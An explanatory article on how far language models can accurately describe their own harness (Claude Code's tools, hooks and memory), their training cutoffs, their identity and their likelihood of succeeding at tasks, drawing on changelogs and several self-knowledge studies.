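# Can language models accurately describe their own tools and features?

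## What is a harness, and how could a model know anything about it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. Most people use a model through a product, such as a chat site or a coding assistant, which adds abilities that the weights alone lack, like opening files or searching the web. When users want to know what the product can do, they often ask the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, encourages this by suggesting "how do I set up hooks?" as a question for its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code also advises users to ask Claude directly which tools a session has loaded.

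However, the product keeps changing after the model's training ends, and the model has no built-in way to inspect the software that runs it. Whether its answer is right depends on how it could have learned about that software.

### The model and the software around it

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A tool is an action that the harness carries out at the model's request, such as reading a file or running a command.

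Suppose a user types "fix the failing tests." Claude Code adds that sentence to a longer text and sends the result to the model. The model cannot run the tests itself, so it produces a request in a set format that names a tool (here Bash, which runs shell commands) and gives the command to run. Claude Code checks the request against the user's permission settings, runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends everything back. The model then produces another request or a final reply. Anthropic calls this cycle the agentic loop, and one task can take dozens of rounds.

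The context is all the text the model can read while producing an answer. Near the start is the system prompt, which contains instructions and facts that the deployer provides before the user speaks. The context also includes tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, purpose and inputs. During a session, Claude Code adds notes that Anthropic calls system reminders, such as the user's standing instructions for a project or a notice that a file has changed on disk. When the context nears its size limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and details from early in the session can disappear.

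Tool descriptions take up room too, so some harnesses defer loading them. A deferred tool is available, but its description loads only after the model searches for it. Anthropic's engineers describe a version for developers in which the model at first sees the search tool but not the names or descriptions of the deferred tools. Claude Code by default defers tools from outside services but still loads their names.

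Much of what the harness does never enters the model's context, and what does enter changes between releases. Claude Code used to give the model a list of allowed tools whenever it denied permission for an action, but it stopped in version 1.0.124, according to Anthropic's changelog. The model also receives some information that the user doesn't. Claude Code limits a session to 200 web searches by default, and when the model reaches the limit, it gets a notice explaining what happened, while the user sees only a search that did nothing.

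A model's weights don't change after training. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Makers often also publish a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which they say the model can answer dependably. Claude Code keeps changing while both dates stay fixed. Anthropic's changelog lists seven dated releases in the twelve days from October 30 to November 10, 2026. A model that answers from its weights therefore describes an older version of the product than the one it is running in.

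### Four routes to an answer

A model can learn facts about its harness from training data. Manuals, changelogs, blog posts and forum threads about a product end up in the text its maker uses to train the next model. An answer based only on the model's weights is a recalled answer. It needs no tools and can be accurate for parts of a product that seldom change. But it doesn't show when its information was current, and readers can't distinguish it from a guess, which the model can write just as fluently when the training data didn't cover the subject.

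The second route is text already in the context. The deployer can update a system prompt or a tool description on the day the product changes, without retraining the model. But such text is short and covers only what the deployer chose to include. It can also be wrong, because the harness that assembles it is software and can have bugs. In version 2.0.68 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed a bug that had made forbidden tools visible to the model, so a model could have read its context correctly and still offered to use a tool that was forbidden.

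A model with suitable tools can also give a looked-up answer, which is based on documentation, code or web pages it reads during the conversation. These sources can provide far more detail than a system prompt has room for, but the model may not see all of it. When Claude Code fetches a web page, a small, fast model usually extracts what seems relevant, and Claude receives the extract instead of the page. Anthropic warns that when a fetch finds no mention of something, the reason may only be that the request did not ask about it.

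Finally, the model can try the feature by calling the tool or changing the setting, and the result is added to its context as text. This can work even for a tool the model should not have. Anthropic's *Tool reference* tells developers to leave a disabled tool out of what Claude receives and to return an error if Claude tries to call it anyway. A trial gives evidence about the current session at that moment, which no manual can provide. It can also have side effects, so a delete command, for example, should not be tested this way.

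A user can check afterwards whether the model looked up its answer, tested it or recalled it. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in a plain text file called the transcript, on the user's machine. The transcript includes an entry for any lookup or trial, so an answer from recall appears without one.

### Five kinds of question

Questions about a model's own tools and features sound alike but concern different things, and a method that answers one can be useless for another.

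A model's weights are an unreliable source for answering "which model is this?" because the harness picks the model and the user can switch it in the middle of a session. The model can read its name in the context if the deployer has put it there. Claude Code's transcript view has also shown which model produced each message since version 1.0.112. Users have reason to ask, because the model can change without them switching it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model and, on some subscription plans, immediately switched users who had picked version 5.1 to the default.

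The tools available in a session depend on the cloud provider, the operating system, the settings and even the model. From version 2.1.233, Claude Code leaves out its task-list tools for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and later models unless the user opts in. Anthropic explains that these models keep track of long jobs without a written checklist. Older descriptions of Claude Code that include a task list were accurate when written but are misleading about such a session. The tool descriptions in the context are a better source, although deferral leaves some of them out.

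The question "What features does the product have, and how does one use them?" covers more than tools. Many features have no tool description because the model never calls them. Instead, the user types a command or the harness acts by itself. Documentation is the natural source for these features, but it describes the product as sold, and a particular session may have fewer. According to Anthropic's tips for experienced users, some capabilities may be unavailable because they are off by default or an organization has disabled them. Anthropic recommends using the /help command to see what is available.

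To tell whether something is broken, a model needs observations such as error messages, logs, or the result of trying again, because a manual only describes what should happen. Claude Code's /doctor command diagnoses faults in the installation and can fix some of them. Observations can also mislead if the harness makes a failure look like a normal result. Before version 2.1.212, for example, Claude could receive the text of an error as if it were search results when the search service was overloaded.

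"What did you just do?" is a question about the current conversation, and training data can't contain anything about that. The record of requests and results is in the context until compaction replaces it with a summary. After that, the record is still in the transcript on disk.

| Question | Training data | Text already in context | Lookup | Trying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | A guess at best | Yes, if the deployer states it | Yes, in the session's records | No |
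| Which tools are available now? | No | Yes, apart from deferred tools | Tool search finds deferred ones | Yes, one tool at a time |
| What features does the product have, and how are they used? | Yes, as of the cutoff | A few of them | Yes | Confirms a single case |
| Is something broken? | Only old, well-known faults | Error messages | Logs, settings, changelogs | Yes |
| What did you just do? | No | Yes, until compaction | Yes, in the transcript | No |

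### One question by each route

A programmer who wants tidy code might ask Claude Code, "Can you run a script after every file edit?" "You" could mean the model, which would run the script through the shell tool each time if it followed the instruction, or the harness, which would run it automatically. The University of Maryland course text *The Important Files of Claude Code* sorts the product's features by whether the user, the model, or the harness triggers them, and puts hooks in the last group. The programmer wants a hook, which is a command that the user registers in advance and that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as after a tool finishes, whatever the model does.

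What a model can recall about hooks depends on when its training data ends. Anthropic released them on June 30, 2025, in version 1.0.38. A model trained only on earlier data has no information about hooks and may well reply that Claude Code doesn't support them. That would be a false denial, which means saying that a feature or tool does not exist when it does. The opposite error is a false claim, which means saying that a feature or tool exists when it does not. For example, in April 2025 Claude Code users gained a shortcut for saving a note to the assistant's memory by starting a message with "#", but Anthropic removed it in version 2.0.70. A model that recommends the shortcut today is making a false claim based on outdated information.

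Now suppose the training data runs to the summer of 2025. The model can recall Anthropic's guide of that time, which lists five events that can trigger a hook and has the user add one through a menu. Its formatting example applies to three tools, Edit, MultiEdit and Write. The recalled "yes" is still correct, but the details are out of date. The current list of built-in tools has no MultiEdit, and the current guide has the user edit a settings file or ask Claude to write the hook. The old example also has a bug. The command puts the path of the edited file in single quotes, and a Unix shell takes anything in single quotes literally. The command therefore checks the text of a placeholder, which does not end in ".ts", and formats nothing, so a model could recall the official example word for word and still give the user a hook that has no effect.

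A model may be able to tell from its context, without any recall, whether a feature exists. *Claude Code System Prompt*, an undated copy on a blog, includes a line about hooks, which are shell commands that users can configure in their settings to run in response to events such as tool calls. From that line, a model can answer that hooks exist and point to the settings, but it would have to find the event's name and the format of the entry elsewhere. A user can also replace the system prompt, which removes the line. The tool descriptions would not help, because a hook is not a tool, so a model that reasoned only from its list of tools could wrongly deny that the feature exists even when it is switched on.

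Looking it up gives a more qualified answer. Anthropic's current guide ties the hook to the PostToolUse event and limits it to the Edit and Write tools, so it misses changes Claude makes by running shell commands. For full coverage, the guide offers a second hook that scans the project once per turn, or a wider filter that also fires after shell commands and lists the changed files. For a particular file, the FileChanged event fires however the change was made. Anthropic introduced that event in releases 2.1.83 to 2.1.85, so even a perfect memory of the 2025 guide would not include it. The hard part of the question was covering every file edit, and neither the recalled answer nor the line in the system prompt addresses it.

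Trying a feature can show that it doesn't work in a particular project, even when the documentation describes the product correctly. In Claude Code, the disableAllHooks setting turns hooks off, and a project's settings file can override the user's own. If a project's file turns hooks off, the user's hook script won't run there. A model that says Claude Code can run the script is right about the product, but it would be wrong to say that the script will run in that project.

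Testing the hook also takes care, because Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation when a hook succeeds. The faulty recipe from 2025 ends without an error, so it would look exactly like a working one. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to add a line of JavaScript with single-quoted strings, then checking the file to see whether the formatter has changed them to double quotes. If it has, the hook runs after an edit made with the Edit tool. But a model that concluded from this test that the script runs after every file edit would be wrong, because the hook doesn't run when the model changes files through the shell.

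## Why does the training cutoff leave a model behind its harness?

A developer has to stop collecting training text before it can train, test and release a model. The model is therefore already behind its harness at release, and it falls further behind with every update to the harness.

New models arrive much less often than new versions of the software. Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released six versions of Opus, one of its lines of large models, 42 to 73 days apart. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, Alejandro AR (2026) used Claude Code's official changelog to count releases from April 2025 to early September 2026, and found them on 258 different days, about half of the days in that period.

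The gap is smaller for a newer model, but it remains. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) gives January 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16. Even if the cutoff was the last day of January, the model's knowledge was 75 days old at release.

Features that launch together with a model show the problem most clearly. On the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a new effort level, "xhigh", to Claude Code (Anthropic, *Changelog*, 2026). Effort levels control how much work a model puts into an answer. Only Opus 4.7 supported xhigh, and other models fall back to "high" when a user picks it. Yet Opus 4.7's training data could not have included any public text about the setting, because the setting came out on the same day as the model. A developer could write about such a feature in advance and train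 the model on that text.

Training data also contains more text about old versions than recent ones. People keep writing tutorials, forum answers and blog posts about a feature for as long as it exists, and the pages usually stay online after it changes. A feature that is two years old at the cutoff has two years of text about it, while one launched in the last week has a few announcements. Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", scripts that coordinate many AI agents, came out on May 28, 2026, three days before the reliable cutoff of Claude Opus 5. At first, the word "workflow" in a user's message could start one. On June 2, two days after the cutoff, Anthropic changed the trigger word to "ultracode", so whatever little Opus 5 had learned about starting a workflow was out of date.

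### Claude Opus 5 by the calendar

Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff of Opus 5 at the end of May 2026. The model's system prompt, published in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), is dated July 24, the day the model was released. The time since the cutoff was 54 days at release and reaches 189 days on December 6.

The changelog has 50 dated Claude Code releases from June 1 to July 25. AR counted 28 in August, and another 58 followed from September 1 to November 10, for a total of 136. Releases continued after that, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first listed version 2.1.335 on December 3.

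| Date in 2026 | Days after the cutoff | Event | Claude Code releases since the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31 | 0 | Reliable cutoff of Opus 5 | 0 |
| July 10 | 40 | Anthropic redesigns Claude's memory | 37 |
| July 24 | 54 | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | 49 |
| September 22 | 114 | Opus 5.5 becomes the default Opus model | 99 |
| November 10 | 163 | Claude Code gains fast mode on Google's Vertex service | 136 |
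| December 6 | 189 | A user can still select Opus 5 | At least 137 |

These counts exaggerate the lag because most lines in the changelog describe bug fixes, which seldom change the answer to a user's question. By AR's classification, fixes have made up at least 56% of the lines every month since February 2026, and additions made up only 6% to 10% by the middle of the year. But the counts also understate the lag, because each release now contains much more. April 2025 had 27 versions and 56 lines of changes, and August 2026 had 28 versions and 735 lines. If additions kept their mid-year share, August alone would have brought 44 to 74 of them.

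Claude's memory feature, which lets it use facts from earlier chats, shows how the lag affects an answer. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory became available on Team plans in September 2025, then on other paid plans, and to free users in March 2026. Throughout that time, Claude summarized what it had learned from a user's chats. On July 10, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate, categorized entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations.

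All the public text Opus 5 could have learned from before its cutoff describes the memory summary, a design Anthropic dropped two weeks before releasing the model. Answering from that text, the model would correctly say that Claude has a memory, but it would send a user who wants Claude to forget one fact looking for a summary that no longer exists. Since August 25, users have been able to delete single items from a list called Topics in the memory settings. The model would also wrongly imply that Claude learns things once a day.

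A later model's training data will include text about the new design, but more about the old one. If that data ran to the end of September 2026, it would cover ten months when the summary was current and less than three when the entries were. Unless the model takes account of the dates on the pages in its training data, most of them will lead it to the wrong answer.

### How recalled answers go wrong

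Some changes leave the answer a model recalls from training usable. On July 3, Anthropic renamed Claude Code's "default" permission mode to "Manual", but the software accepts both names, so old instructions still work.

When a feature is removed after the training cutoff, what the model learned about it becomes false. According to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), Ultraplan, a command for drafting a plan in the cloud, entered early preview in the week of April 6. Opus 5 could have learned about it from the seven weeks of text before its cutoff, but Anthropic removed the command on August 4. A user who follows the model's advice today will soon find that the feature no longer exists.

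A change is harder to notice when a command keeps its name but does something different. Until July 17, typing /fork in Claude Code started a subagent, a helper that takes on part of the work, inside the current session. Since then, /fork has copied the conversation into a new session that runs in the background, and /subtask starts the subagent instead. Someone who follows instructions a model recalls from before the change will get a different result without an error message.

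Recalled answers can even become correct again by accident. Anthropic has changed its mind several times about whether a subagent may start subagents of its own:

- On June 10, it allowed them to do so, up to five levels deep.
- On July 21, it turned this off by default.
- On July 24, in the release that introduced Opus 5, it turned nesting back on with a limit of three levels.

A model that had learned the rule in force in May would answer "no". That answer was wrong for six weeks, right for three days, and wrong again from the day Opus 5 came out. A check on July 22 would have found it correct, but that result would have stayed true for only two more days.

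A model's tools can also change after its release. Opus 5 had Claude Code's task-list tools for its first few weeks, until the mid-August Claude Code release described in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233* removed them. Training Opus 5 on the tools it had at launch could not have kept its answer correct after that change.

### Prompts and documentation fall behind too

The weights are the slowest part to update, but the texts that could correct them also fall behind. A system prompt, for example, stays out of date until someone edits it. Claude for PowerPoint launched on February 5, 2026, the same day as Opus 4.6, but Willison notes that the Opus 4.6 prompt did not mention it. The Opus 4.7 prompt, ten weeks later, did.

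The prompt for Opus 5 was slightly out of date from the start. It describes Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as a desktop app that people can reach remotely through the mobile app. But on July 7, Anthropic had begun offering Cowork itself on the web and on phones. Because the rollout began with one subscription plan and was due to take several weeks, the description was still accurate for some users on July 24 but misleading for others.

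The prompt's list of Anthropic's newest public models became outdated faster. It names Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic released successors to all four between September 1 and October 7, so every entry was out of date within 75 days. A model relying on that list would name the wrong models as the newest even if it read the prompt correctly.

Documentation can omit features the installed software has or describe features it lacks. In August, Anthropic documented an existing option for resuming a remote session. A model that had searched the manual before then could have found nothing and denied that the option existed. Documentation can also contain errors. In July, Anthropic corrected a two-week-old release note about which versions of tmux, a program for managing terminal windows, support a display feature.

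The documentation can also be newer than the user's software. Since June 4, organizations have been able to set a maximum version of Claude Code, and newer versions won't start. An employee whose company does this runs an old version while the online documentation describes the latest. A model that looks up a new command there may report the documentation accurately and still give the employee an instruction that fails. A model trained when the old version was current may give the correct answer from memory.

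Two people with the same version may also have different features. Before July 1, Anthropic was gradually switching users to subagents that run in the background by default, so the version number alone was not enough to tell which behaviour a user had.

Each lag has a different remedy. Fixing outdated weights requires a new model, while the deployer can fix an outdated prompt by editing it. When documentation and software disagree, somebody has to revise the documentation, update the software or find the documentation for the installed version.

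### Old habits in code and tool calls

Models have the same problem when they write code that uses other people's software. Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and maintainers rename or remove some of these functions over time. The training data contains more old example code than new, so a model may write a function call that worked in an earlier version of a library but fails in the current one.

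Anthropic has had to deal with this for its own programming interface. Claude Code comes with a "skill", a set of instructions that the model loads when writing programs that use Claude. On July 24 the company changed the skill to recommend Opus 5 by default and added steps for moving from Opus 4.8. On September 3 it replaced old model names in the skill's Go, Java and C# examples. A model that copied the earlier examples would have written outdated code. The changelog gives no error rates, so it can't show how much the skill improves the programs that Claude writes.

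Models can pick up habits from practice in training as well as from the text they read. Developers train coding models partly by having them carry out tasks with tools, and a model may keep calling a tool that was useful in training when its harness doesn't have it. In April 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude called a "commit" skill that did not exist, and users saw the message "Unknown skill: commit". In programming, committing means saving a set of changes to a project's history, and some users had set up their own command with that name. Either a habit from training or an example in the model's instructions would explain the calls, but Anthropic did not publish the cause.

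Harness developers can make outdated calls less harmful. On June 15, Anthropic removed the tools for creating and deleting teams of agents but left an old "team_name" input on another tool. Claude Code accepts the value and ignores it, so a model that fills it in can still get its work done. Keeping the input also protects users' existing scripts, so it doesn't prove that models were making the mistake. But when an outdated call succeeds, the model gets no evidence that its knowledge is out of date.

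### Where does a model's knowledge end?

The lag would matter less if a model could identify which information from its training was too old or too sparse to use. It has no list of its training documents. The system prompt may give its official cutoff, but that date describes the training data, and the model may retain little about the last months before it.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' claims about their knowledge match what they can answer. They were interested in finance, where researchers test forecasting models on past events and must be sure the models haven't already learned the outcomes. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, share prices of 50 large companies and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

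One item concerns the inflation rate in June 2023. The first prompt asks the model to pick the correct figure from four values. The second lists each value twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that it is guessing. The third asks the model to predict the figure, using the same paired options, and the fourth adds an instruction to answer as if the date were May 31, 2023. The prompts forbid browsing and tool use, so every answer comes from the model's weights.

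Some of these facts are easy to guess. For 47% of the numerical items, repeating the previous month's value gives the correct choice, so the researchers excluded those items when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. After these adjustments, 1,340 facts remained, on which random guessing would score about 27%.

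| Model | Correct answers | Says it knows | Correct when it says it knows | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured correct answers on the 1,340 facts and claims of knowledge on all 2,226. The last column avoids this problem. GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, more than twice the rate of guessing. The two small Qwen models instead overstated their knowledge, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

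The claims still carry some information, since all four larger models did better on facts they said they knew, even among facts from the same period. That difference was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ends and when it stops claiming to know facts. They placed the end of knowledge at the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. They placed the end of its claims where it answered "I know" less than half as often as it did for those years. For GPT-5, both fell in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. The model denied knowing any of the 231 later facts.

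Llama-3.3-70B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims of knowledge continued until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Anyone who relied on Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023 would have credited the model with two and a half years of financial knowledge that it could not demonstrate. The estimates depend on the chosen thresholds. With a looser rule, Llama's gap stayed at six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

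Telling the models to answer as of an earlier date changed what they said about their knowledge but hardly affected their answers. With that instruction, GPT-5 went from saying it already knew the outcome in 39% of cases to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. A date in a prompt can therefore make a model sound ignorant without removing anything from its weights. But DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often with the instruction than without it.

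The two kinds of error resemble familiar answers about a harness. A model like Llama-3.3-70B, asked about a feature from the last year before its cutoff, may describe it confidently despite knowing almost nothing about it. A model like GPT-5 may say it doesn't know a command that it could have named correctly. Users therefore can't tell whether the information is current just from a confident answer or an admission of ignorance. This evidence is indirect, because the questions were about share prices rather than software, and the tested models are older than those in use in late 2026. Multiple-choice options are also a crude substitute for what a model would write in its own words.

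Models have particular trouble with events close to their training cutoff. Amayuelas and colleagues showed that models fail to hedge about these events, a finding cited in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (September 2026). That paper includes a separate category of questions for this failure and adjusts it to each model's cutoff, because an event that is well covered in one model's training data can be missing from another's.

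### Rejecting true statements

When a user mentions something that happened after the cutoff, the model may wrongly tell the user that it is false instead of admitting ignorance. The system prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this. Its training data contained a lot about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, so a user who called him the president seemed to be repeating that claim.

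The old information was true, but it led to an error because the model applied it to a later election that it had seen too little text about. By February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Trump had been in office for over a year. Anthropic left the sentence out of the prompt for Opus 4.7, which Willison attributes to the newer cutoff of January 2026. That fits the dates, but Opus 4.7 may also have been better at accepting corrections, and we can't tell from the removal which explanation is right.

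Opus 5 needed a similar correction about Anthropic's own products. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. All of this happened after the model's cutoff. If a user mentioned that the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the two models, their names would be unfamiliar to Opus 5 and the story would seem unlikely. The prompt therefore includes the dates, a statement that this notice is the model's only source of information about the events, and an instruction not to deny them.

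Such a notice covers only events that someone at the company thought to include. For other events after May 2026, Anthropic instructs Opus 5 neither to confirm nor to deny claims it can't check by searching. The rule guards against both denying that real new features exist and agreeing with users about features that never existed.

Changes to a harness can cause the same false denials on a smaller scale. Claude's memory settings include a Topics list, but everything Opus 5 could have read about Claude's memory before its cutoff describes a summary. If Opus 5 treats that description as complete, it will tell a user who mentions the list that it doesn't exist.

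## What does a model know about itself from training alone?

Training leaves gaps in what a model knows about its harness and itself, including its own name. The public text it learned from predates the model, so it describes other models, though the maker can add documents that state the new model's name and abilities. Several recent tests measure how much a model can report about itself without help from its context.

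### Asking a model to identify itself

In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) had the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI guess their own names. The models ran without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model could make several guesses and give each a probability. The probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so a model could give two names 70% each. They therefore show which names a model favoured but can't be read as betting odds.

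The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large lines) or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In an ordinary chat, the system prompt would include their tier and version.

Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many standard tests into one scale for comparing models over time. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume jobs, like sorting and extracting data, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

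Fable 5.2 leads the index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 166 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models were at the top by November.

Variengien let the models search the web and run code to test their own abilities. The models' estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from one inference, in which a model found its training cutoff and assumed it must be a model released after that date.

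A Claude model that dated itself by its knowledge could be any of several versions. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) estimated models' cutoffs by quizzing them about events on particular days and finding where their accuracy dropped. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards all seemed to have cutoffs around late December 2025. Opus 5 did no better than the others, even on versions of programming packages, although Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026. If Shankar is right, Opus 5 also lacks about five months of Claude Code's history that its official cutoff implies it would cover.

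Running code can show whether a model can solve a particular hard problem, but the model's place on the index also depends on how it and other models do on many other tests.

Variengien labels the post "Quick experimental results". The test may also have given OpenAI's models a clue about how long ago they were trained, because OpenAI's interface adds the current date to every request, as Shankar found. The finding that models can identify their family but not their version is less likely to be an accident of the method, since *Know Thyself?* (2025) reached the same conclusion with an earlier set of models.

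### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models misidentify even their own model family. In August 2026, *Who do LLMs self identify as* reported a survey of 190 models with no system prompt. Each model was asked eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models named another family at least once.

That figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because each model had 320 chances to make a mistake. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would have about a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 320 independent tries. The median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers, but the rate across all models was about 8%, so fewer than half of the models made nearly all the mistakes.

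A smaller survey from March, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, gives the rates at which individual models misnamed themselves in their written reasoning or replies. Of the 102 models tested, 36 or 38 did so at least once (the post gives both numbers). The rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which would introduce itself as Claude when a user had only typed "hi".

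Some newer models still make this mistake. In September 2026, The Stochastic Parrot's *The Self-Assessment* reported that five of 23 models named the wrong maker when first asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro named Claude all three times, and MiniMax M3 gave three different names, none its own. Grok 4.7 correctly named xAI twice and named Claude once. AI runs the outlet and Claude Opus 5 judged the answers, so these results are weaker evidence than the surveys that published their data and code.

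The August survey also found both consistent and scattered mistakes. When Kimi K2 and its close relatives gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time, which suggests that they had learned a particular identity. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong in 88% of its answers, but those answers were spread over more than a dozen names, as one would expect from a model that had learned no identity.

Researchers were studying these failures by 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* catalogues that year's Situational Awareness Dataset, which has 16 sets of questions on whether a model knows that it is a language model and can reason about its situation. In November 2024, Kun Li and colleagues published a study of "LLM identity confusion". Chatbox, a chat app that works with many companies' models, cites that study when it tells users not to judge a model's version by asking "who are you?"

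Models can also be unreliable on facts that are true of every language model. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could more feasibly persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to messages or by relying on charm and good looks. On questions of this kind, 18 models from 2025 and earlier scored on average only 62% above random guessing.

### Where the self-description comes from

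Variengien suggests that a model's view of itself may come more from text about earlier leading models than from its own behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Recent models have gone through millions of such attempts at very hard tasks, yet Variengien found no sign that they have learned this about themselves.

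A possible reason is that the grade in this training changes how the model acts, but doesn't require it to learn a sentence such as "I can solve problems of this kind." A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while its description of its own ability still comes from articles about its predecessors.

Text about other models also explains some of the wrong names. According to the August survey, nearly every assistant claimed for a while after ChatGPT's release that OpenAI had made it, because ChatGPT was the main example of an AI assistant in the training data. Later models learned from text about several assistants, and their mistakes were more varied.

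But text about other models can't be the whole explanation, because it would lead most models to give the wrong family name. Makers also train their models to take on a character, which usually has a name. That would explain why the median model is almost always right about its family. It would also explain why a model doesn't know its version, if the maker reuses character training across tiers and versions, though none of these surveys tested this. Variengien's explanation is therefore more convincing for models' low estimates of their ability than for their names, where deliberate training seems to matter more.

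Tests in different languages suggest that a model can know its name in one language but not in another. Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. A model uses the same weights in every language, so one that had learned its name firmly should be able to give it in all of them. The pattern makes more sense if each model learned its name mostly from text in some languages, and in others learned the names of rival assistants from text about them.

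Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn Claude's name along with its skills. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Kimi's steady claim to be Claude is consistent with that accusation. Distillation is a less plausible explanation for Claude calling itself Qwen or DeepSeek in Chinese. Claude could have learned to do that from ordinary web pages that contain those models' answers.

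Reputation may also affect the guesses. *Know Thyself?* tested whether models could recognize their own writing and found that most of them attributed texts to GPT or Claude. In their reasoning, the models often associated these two families with advanced AI and high-quality text. A model that reasons this way is judging which name fits good writing, so it would give the same answer whoever wrote the text.

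Even with an empty system prompt, the software that serves a model can also change how it describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. In eight small open models, adding the template produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer statements like "I feel". In three of them, Maczan found a pattern of internal activity that controlled the disclaimers. Adding this pattern without the template restored the disclaimers, while a random pattern of the same size had little effect. In the August survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's Vertex service than through Anthropic's own.

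### Predicting success at a task

A user may care less about a model's name than about whether it can do a job. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict this.

In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted them separately. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though more capable Claude models were better at it and less overconfident.

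In the second experiment, the model's predictions affected its earnings. It received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve would accept only those and average 50 cents per offer. The model saw the result of each job it accepted before considering the next offer.

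Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline offers and was accepting about half by the fifth one, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and made almost no profit. Sonnet had become more cautious but not much better at telling which tasks it could do. After failing about half the time, every model still put its chance of success above 50%. The models' choices were close to rational given those estimates, so the poor results came from the estimates.

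In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 longer programming tasks that involved fixing faults in real software with up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of solving the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

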